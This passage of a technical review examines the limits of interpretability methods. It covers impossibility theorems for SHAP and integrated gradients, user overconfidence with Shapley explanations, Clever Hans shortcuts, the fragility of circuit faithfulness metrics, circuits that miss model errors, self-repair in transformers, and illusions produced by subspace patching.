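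They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the cases include these mixed combinations. They proved that an input with a Shapley value of zero in all of these cases has no effect on the output in any of them. They also proved a version for small values that holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. The fix takes little compute and seems well worth using, but it only shows which inputs are safe to drop. The inputs of the product and the average are already independent, so their charts are still identical after shuffling.

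### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks whether attributions can at least answer questions about the model's behaviour near one case. People use them this way. In a study of cancer trials that the paper cites, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

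The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of baseline cases:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input receives the attribution it would receive from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline case to the actual one and multiplies it by the distance in each input.

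The result also depends on two assumptions. First, the input can vary around its current value, and at least some baseline cases lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has that behaviour and receives that attribution.

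A model with one input between −1 and 1 shows why. By completeness, the attribution at $x = 0.1$ equals $f(0.1)$ minus the average output. Suppose the output rises near that point and $f(0.1) = 0.1$. The attribution is then 0 if the average output is 0.1, and 1 if the average is −0.9. Both averages are possible without changing the model near 0.1, because the outputs further away can make up the difference. The same is true of a model whose output falls near 0.1, so we can't tell from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling.

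Anyone who uses such an attribution to decide between two behaviours therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Both are calculated for the least favourable model, and a coin flip does equally well on these measures.

The theorem alone doesn't show that SHAP fails in practice, because the least favourable model may be nothing like the ones people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients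 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on images, but this is weaker evidence against the methods because each input was a single pixel.

The gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, since that is what it measures. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered cases. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The test relies on a known limit to how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

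*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general test of whether an explanation is informative. It starts with all the functions the model could be, keeps those that match the model's prediction for one case, and then keeps only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less complex set, where complexity is roughly how well functions in the set can fit random noise. A gradient at one point isn't informative about differentiable functions because, although it rules out many of them, the rest can still take almost any values elsewhere. For the same reason, SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

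Both become informative when we know something else about the model, such as a limit on its curvature or on the depth of the tree. For example, someone who knows that a model is a weighted sum can read the weights off the Shapley values, but without that knowledge they cannot rule out the product. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods are adequate under the AI Act, whose Article 86 establishes a right to an explanation.

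### Direct and indirect influence in time series

Another problem arises when inputs influence each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual attribution scores cannot show which past values a forecasting model depends on directly.

Suppose today's value, $t$, is yesterday's value, $y$, plus random noise with a mean of zero. One model forecasts tomorrow's value as $t$, and another as $t - 2y$. Someone who knows only $y$ would expect an output of $y$ from the first model and $-y$ from the second. A score based on how much learning $y$ changes the expected output, averaged by size, is therefore the same for both models, although only the second uses $y$ directly.

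The argument is sound for scores of that kind, but the paper extends it to SHAP, and its own experiments don't support that. KernelSHAP gave yesterday's value a score of 0.00 in a model that did not use it directly and 0.42 in one that did. A third model contained a term with both values that cancelled to zero on all real data, where today's value was always an exact multiple of yesterday's. KernelSHAP scored yesterday's value at 0.20 in this model. The paper counts that as an error because the term never affects a real forecast, but someone who wanted to know how the model computes its forecast could reasonably call the score correct.

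Methods that replace an input with realistic alternatives had the opposite weakness. Two of them, FIT and WinIT, gave zero whether or not there was a direct dependence. A third, Dynamask, was right on all three models, but it gave the real dependence a score of only 0.01.

The paper is also inconsistent about the cause. The abstract attributes the failure to the way methods compute the scores and not to "the scalar format itself", while a later passage calls the failure representational and proposes a table with an entry for every source, target and time lag. With one series and one forecast, that table also has a single number per input, so these examples can't show that the format is the cause. The product of two inputs is a better case for a richer format, because a single score per input can't record that one input's effect depends on another, but the proposed table can't record that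 either.

### What people conclude from the scores

Even when the scores contain enough information, someone has to combine them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people without technical training do this. They showed participants 16 loan requests at a time, with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default and colours representing the Shapley values. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven facts about each borrower. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online.

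Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after each stage. The test had eight questions about what the model would predict for new requests.

| Stage | Mean rating, moderated | Mean rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
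| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got an average of 2.85 questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Participants' ratings of their own understanding barely changed after they answered the questions, but fell after they saw their results. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's ratings even fell below those they had given before seeing any explanation.

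Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of what went wrong. They noticed that the inputs interacted but misjudged how much. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that other facts, such as gender, also had an effect. Some assumed that increasing an input always pushed the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

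The study shows that people were overconfident, but not that SHAP made their understanding worse. Every participant saw explanations before taking the test, so the only baseline is guessing. The participants were also laypeople who spent about ten minutes with the explanations, or under four minutes online, so specialists with more time might do better.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Combining local explanations can also work very well. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older Fisher vector classifier, which scored 81.6% and 80.5% at recognising horses on a standard test. Heatmaps for individual pictures showed that the older classifier often relied on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their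 source. The researchers who built and used the dataset had not noticed the tags for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked for such patterns in all the horse pictures at once. They made a heatmap for each picture, shrank it to a 20-by-20 grid, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar heatmaps. This produced four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, on the tag in upright pictures in the third, and on the tag in wide pictures in the fourth. Clustering the pictures themselves did not separate these groups, so the heatmaps added information about the classifier.

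The shortcut was easier to find because the tag was nearly always in the same place. A score for the bottom left corner means much the same thing in every picture, and even the average heatmap showed the corner clearly. A shortcut based on colour or texture could appear anywhere in a picture and would be much harder to find this way.

When a model treats groups of cases differently, clustering its explanations preserves differences that averaging hides. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, trained a network on data in which only input A was useful for half the cases and only input B for the rest. Their method grouped 2,000 LIME explanations into 953 with a weight of 0.93 on A and 1,047 with a weight of 0.95 on B. Averaging all of them would have given A about 0.47 and B about 0.53, almost the same result as for a model that multiplies two inputs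 or one that averages them. The method could not tell those two models apart, however, because it converts attributions to absolute shares before clustering, and both models would give each input half the weight in every case.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested what the heatmaps suggested by editing the pictures. The older classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they added the tag. Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the neural network's decision. These edits would have exposed a misleading heatmap. Heatmaps can mislead, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau found in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, where seven of eight related heatmap methods highlighted parts of an image that the network could not use.

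They also concluded no more than the evidence supported, since a few pictures are enough to show that a classifier uses a tag. Ruling out other shortcuts is harder, as in the audits for deception. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand without finding a comparable shortcut. They discovered only through the clustering that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the software had added to make the pictures square.

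## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour show how the model produces it?

Attributions to a model's inputs leave out the steps between input and output. A circuit is supposed to supply those steps, and researchers often defend one with a single number. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run the rest on the task, and compare its output with the full model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual score:

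$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same average as the model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can be above 1 or below 0. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit is a simpler ratio, $m(C)/m(M)$.

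An average can hide a mismatch on the most informative prompts. Suppose a model favours the right name by 3.6 on 99 prompts and the wrong name by 0.5 on one. A circuit that favours the right name by 3.6 on all 100 averages 3.6, while the model averages 3.56. If the empty circuit's average is 0, the circuit scores 1.01, although it gives a different answer from the model on the only prompt the model gets wrong.

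### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that an experimenter makes when ablating a model, such as what to replace the ablated activity with. They found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same set of choices. They then rescored the IOI circuit under different choices.

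Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular word positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially, and the median prompt scored well over 100%. This is a concern because that test most closely matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues ignored the word positions, or when they replaced the ablated activity with its value on another prompt (resample ablation) instead of an average (mean ablation). Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

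Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. This happens when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 30,000%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a close match on one prompt can also be a coincidence, in which case adding more of the real mechanism to the circuit could make the match worse.

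Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is partly a choice of task. Their example is a tiny transformer that reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". Its mechanism is known because researchers compiled it from a program. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with its value on another prompt, which changes nothing, so the connection is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection is included. Likewise, someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name at all should use zero ablation, because mean ablation leaves that decision in place and tests only the choice between the names.

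Scores for circuits found by automated methods also depend on which connections are kept in the test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five language models that had to copy a sequence of tokens. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the search had selected. Much of a circuit's apparent success can therefore come from connections that are not in it. In the IOI circuit, however, testing the connections alone had raised the score, so published figures cannot be corrected in a simple way.

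### The worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from its model's. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model give every possible next token the same probability. If the model is almost certain of a token, a divergence of 0.6 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.8 means about 1 in 7,000.

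They tested the IOI circuit and two others. In the docstring task, a small model names the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. Each test paired a prompt with a second prompt that supplied the replacement activity. These are the results for a million pairs matched as in the original studies:

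| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit held up well, but the other two failed badly on some ordinary prompts. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Stephen", while the circuit continues with "Jacob" with high confidence.

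In their main experiment, the second prompt could also mention a different object and place, which raised the IOI circuit's mean divergence to 5.15. They defend this harsher test by arguing that changing the object and place shouldn't matter, because the published explanation mentions neither. That is a fair test of the explanation as stated, but it also scrambles information that the model may use for other purposes, so the results of the milder test are stronger evidence against the circuit.

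The IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts with a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a prompt involves something romantic. The evidence for this is weak, because the dataset contained only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs in the harsher test, including the very worst, involved a basketball. But the object clearly made a difference, and the published circuit doesn't explain why.

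They also calculated that about 31,000 random prompts are enough for such a search to put an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. The limit does not constrain behaviour on the remaining 0.1% of prompts or on prompts of other kinds.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Another test is whether the circuit agrees with the model on prompts the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, split prompts by whether the full model answered correctly and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as matching only if it gave the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The docstring model, choosing among 14 argument names, was wrong on 35% of its prompts.

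They tested the hand-built circuits and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The automated searches tried to match the model's output probabilities, with no extra reward for the right answer. The results under mean ablation were:

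| Circuit | Faithfulness $F$ | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, hand-built (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning (256 to 268 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, hand-built (8 heads) | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
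| Docstring, ACDC (52 connections) | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 connections) | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The IOI task offers only two names to choose from, so a coin flip would reproduce half of GPT-2 small's errors. The hand-built circuit reproduces 15.2% of them, because it usually gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one. Across all prompts, the circuit agrees with the model about 98.8% of the time. A program that always gave the right name would agree 99.1% of the time without explaining anything about GPT-2 small.

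The docstring results are more mixed. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the model's errors slightly better than its correct answers, so a circuit can capture many of a model's mistakes. But that circuit had the lowest faithfulness score of the four, and the hand-built circuit, which had the highest, reproduced the fewest errors.

The IOI result may have occurred because the searches included too few errors, only 135 in 13,000 prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Switching to resample ablation led to a similar trade-off, with the hand-built circuit reproducing 40.6% of the errors but only 91.2% of the correct answers. Some of the gain on errors may just be noise, since a coin flip would reproduce 50% of them.

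### What the missing heads were doing

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-built circuit lacked. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position in the sentence, and added 63 of them to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors (75.1%), up from 32 (14.2%). Its agreement with the model's correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit therefore matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so its total agreement with the model hardly changed.

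Adding any parts might reproduce more of the errors, so they also tried random additions with a similar structure. These reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced only 20%. The 63 additions therefore contain something specific to the errors, but they more than triple the size of the circuit, and the larger circuit still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors.

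Zhang and colleagues traced two influences missing from the original circuit, one of which comes from the object. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone, and GPT-2 small wrongly continues with "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information from the word "bone" to the S-inhibition heads, which normally keep the name movers from copying the repeated name. This information alters the S-inhibition heads' signal, so the name movers copy the repeated name instead. When Zhang and colleagues put only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

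They also replaced the information from the object with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. For 68 of those, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, which confirms that much of the object's influence passes through these heads. They did not find out which property of the object matters, but the result fits the earlier finding that the circuit did worse with some objects than with others.

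The other influence comes from five heads in the first layer. They alter how the model represents the right name, so the name movers pick it up less and the heads that lower its score pick it up more. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The original account of the parts largely holds up, but it left out the other influences on them. A test on mostly correct answers was unlikely to reveal this omission.

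### Larger models and close calls

The same pattern appeared in some larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) on multiple-choice science questions, and Llama on subtraction. Gemma got 38% of the harder science questions used in the circuit search wrong, so errors were not rare. A circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

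However, models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits, and a small difference between circuit and model can then change the choice. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. A Llama circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. Near-ties therefore explain the whole gap for this circuit. After matching, Gemma still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points on the easier science questions at several circuit sizes. The subtraction results are weak evidence here, because only 20 errors had a match.

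Matching hardly affected the result for the hand-built IOI circuit, which agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. The evidence is therefore strong for IOI but much weaker for larger models, where the gap in agreement depends on the task and the size of the circuit.

It is debatable whether a circuit should have to reproduce errors. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds, and an explanation of how people add numbers needn't predict every slip. But the omitted heads presumably influence many correct answers too, without changing which name the model predicts. An auditor is also likely to care more about the failures. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct and wrong answers separately. They regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could arrive at the same wrong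 answer in a different way from the model.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of addition problems and box problems, in which the model has to recall what is in a given box. The circuit they found did well on both tasks, but when they searched for a circuit for each task separately, each circuit did very badly on the other task.

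| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the two separate circuits: 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who thought these prompts formed one task would get a high score and might describe a mechanism that no single prompt uses.

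This can happen within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and compared 136 pairs of circuits from different variants. Only 43 pairs were interchangeable, meaning that each circuit worked about as well on the other variant's prompts as that variant's own circuit. A circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attributions before searching for circuits, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heatmaps.

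### Agents that explain circuits

Even when a circuit contains the right components, someone has to work out what each one does and how they fit together. AI agents can now do some of this work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested them on 84 small transformers with known circuits, with 163 components in total. The agent observes each component, proposes what it does, tests the idea with an intervention, and gives the component one of five role tags and a short description. It then infers what the whole circuit computes.

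| Model behind the agent | Role tags correct | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Khan and colleagues report these as separate averages, but Qwen-3-Coder must sometimes have tagged every part of a circuit correctly and still got the whole wrong. It misdescribed 63 of the 84 tasks and gave about 54 components the wrong tag. Even if each wrong tag was in a different circuit, at least nine circuits had only correct tags and a wrong summary. These are weak examples of a correct account of the parts misleading about the whole, because the tags are very coarse ("mapper" covers almost any transformation of a single input) and Qwen-3-Coder's fuller descriptions were mostly poor.

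Gemini showed the reverse pattern, with better summaries than descriptions of the parts. This is not very surprising, because the agents also saw examples of inputs and outputs and were told to trust these over the mechanism if the two conflicted. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without telling it how to work. It identified the whole task as often as their own agent did with the same model, but it carried out an intervention in only 15 of these tasks and never loaded the transformer in four. A correct summary is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

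Gemini did much worse on a real model. Khan and colleagues gave the agents ten components of Llama-3-8B from a circuit that adds three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini one. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because its output pointed towards the answer, even when removing the component made little difference.

Published circuits are a less reliable test for such agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuits. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. The experts' labels were also sometimes wrong. An earlier study had labelled one head in an IOI circuit a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends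 to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would be marked down for disagreeing with the published label.

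## What do experiments on one component at a time miss?

Researchers usually look for the parts of a circuit by removing or patching one component at a time and keeping those that affect the output. Suppose a small network outputs the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and both equal 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, so this method would miss both, even though setting them both to zero changes the output to 0.

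If the network outputs the smaller number instead, the mistake runs the other way. Removing either number takes the output from 1 to 0, so each seems to account for all of it, and the two effects add up to 2 when the total is only 1. The gap is called the interaction:

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(\{a,b\}) - \Delta(\{a\}) - \Delta(\{b\})$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the output falls when the experimenter removes the components in brackets. The interaction is 1 for the larger number, −1 for the smaller and 0 for a plain sum. Experiments on single components measure only the last two terms, so they can't tell these networks' interactions apart from zero.

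### Components that compensate

The name movers in the IOI circuit resemble the first network, since backup heads make up for nearly all of the loss when an experimenter ablates the name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would reward a model for having spare components.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and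 layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, hence the name "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads. Late neuron layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

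Only the first response involves something like a backup component. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.6. Removing the layer also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.4, even though no other component has taken over the layer's function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found it for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. An experimenter therefore can't correct for self-repair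 by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

Part of the repair doesn't come from any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything else in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

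Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against setting a head's output to zero, partly because this can distort the scale more than replacing the output with a realistic value.

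Some neurons also take part in the repair, but they differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens.

The name "backup head" is also a local label. On ordinary text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names without ablation. They also start copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally receive. Several heads may be able to do the job, with the earliest one doing it and its output signaling to the others that the job is done. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative, and note that some kinds of head don't seem to have any backup.

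They argue that self-repair is a manageable problem for circuit searches. A search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would stand out even if the search measured only a fraction of their real effect. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete, but less reassuring for the narrow sets of prompts that most circuit studies use, such as the IOI sentences, where compensation was almost total.

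### Every subset of twelve neurons

An experimenter can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The study responds to an example in Cammarata's essay about readable neurons. In that example, Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when 18 neurons related to the film are removed. Removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz asked what such a demonstration can establish, but did not test those 18 neurons.

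The first experiment tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The chosen neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly, with no notable interaction between any two. Zeroing the group also had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

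When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because the neurons were doing nearly the same thing on every question. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model relies on, and there is no sign that this signal contains anything about Paris in particular. By the usual standards, the neurons still count as helping the model recall capitals. Testing all 4,096 subsets did not reveal the problem, because every test replaced the activations with zero rather than with another value.

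The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often made the model prefer the answer to the first step (in this example, Simba). Doing the same to random neurons never did. Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer.

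| Model | Questions | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Of these, also changed by two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets that worked had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. A single neuron was enough for some other questions.

These separate subsets could be backups for each other, but they could also arise because the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 2.5, and patching any of six neurons lowers this margin by 1. Patching any three of them will change the answer, so there are ten ways to split the six into two groups that each work, although no neuron compensates for another. Yavuz's results look more like this than like the network that outputs the larger number. Large interactions between pairs were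 rare, and the effects of single neurons predicted those of subsets fairly well, though they overstated them by about a fifth. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's original preference was weak. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming.

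Several groups of neurons can therefore each change the answer, and none of them has to be "the" mechanism. The evidence is small in scale, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits without checking what the model would write. It is also unclear to what extent these neurons represent Simba. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the preference for the right answer by 85 to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer.

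### A patch that opens an unused path

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an experiment that can make an unimportant one look important. It involves patching only part of a component's activity, the part along one direction $v$ of length 1. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activity on two inputs, patching from A into B gives

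$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

This is a natural thing to do if features are directions.

One example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never does. Only unit 3 passes the input to the output.

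Now suppose the input is 1, and the experimenter patches in activity from a run where it was 5.

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2, in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, $v$ is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activity along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in one run and $5/\sqrt{2}$ in the other, entirely because of unit 1. The patch makes up this difference by moving along $v$, which adds 2 to units 1 and 2. The change to unit 1 has no effect, but unit 2 now has a value of 2, which it never has on a real input, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although unit 3 still holds a 1. An experimenter who saw only this result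 would conclude that the direction carries the input to the output.

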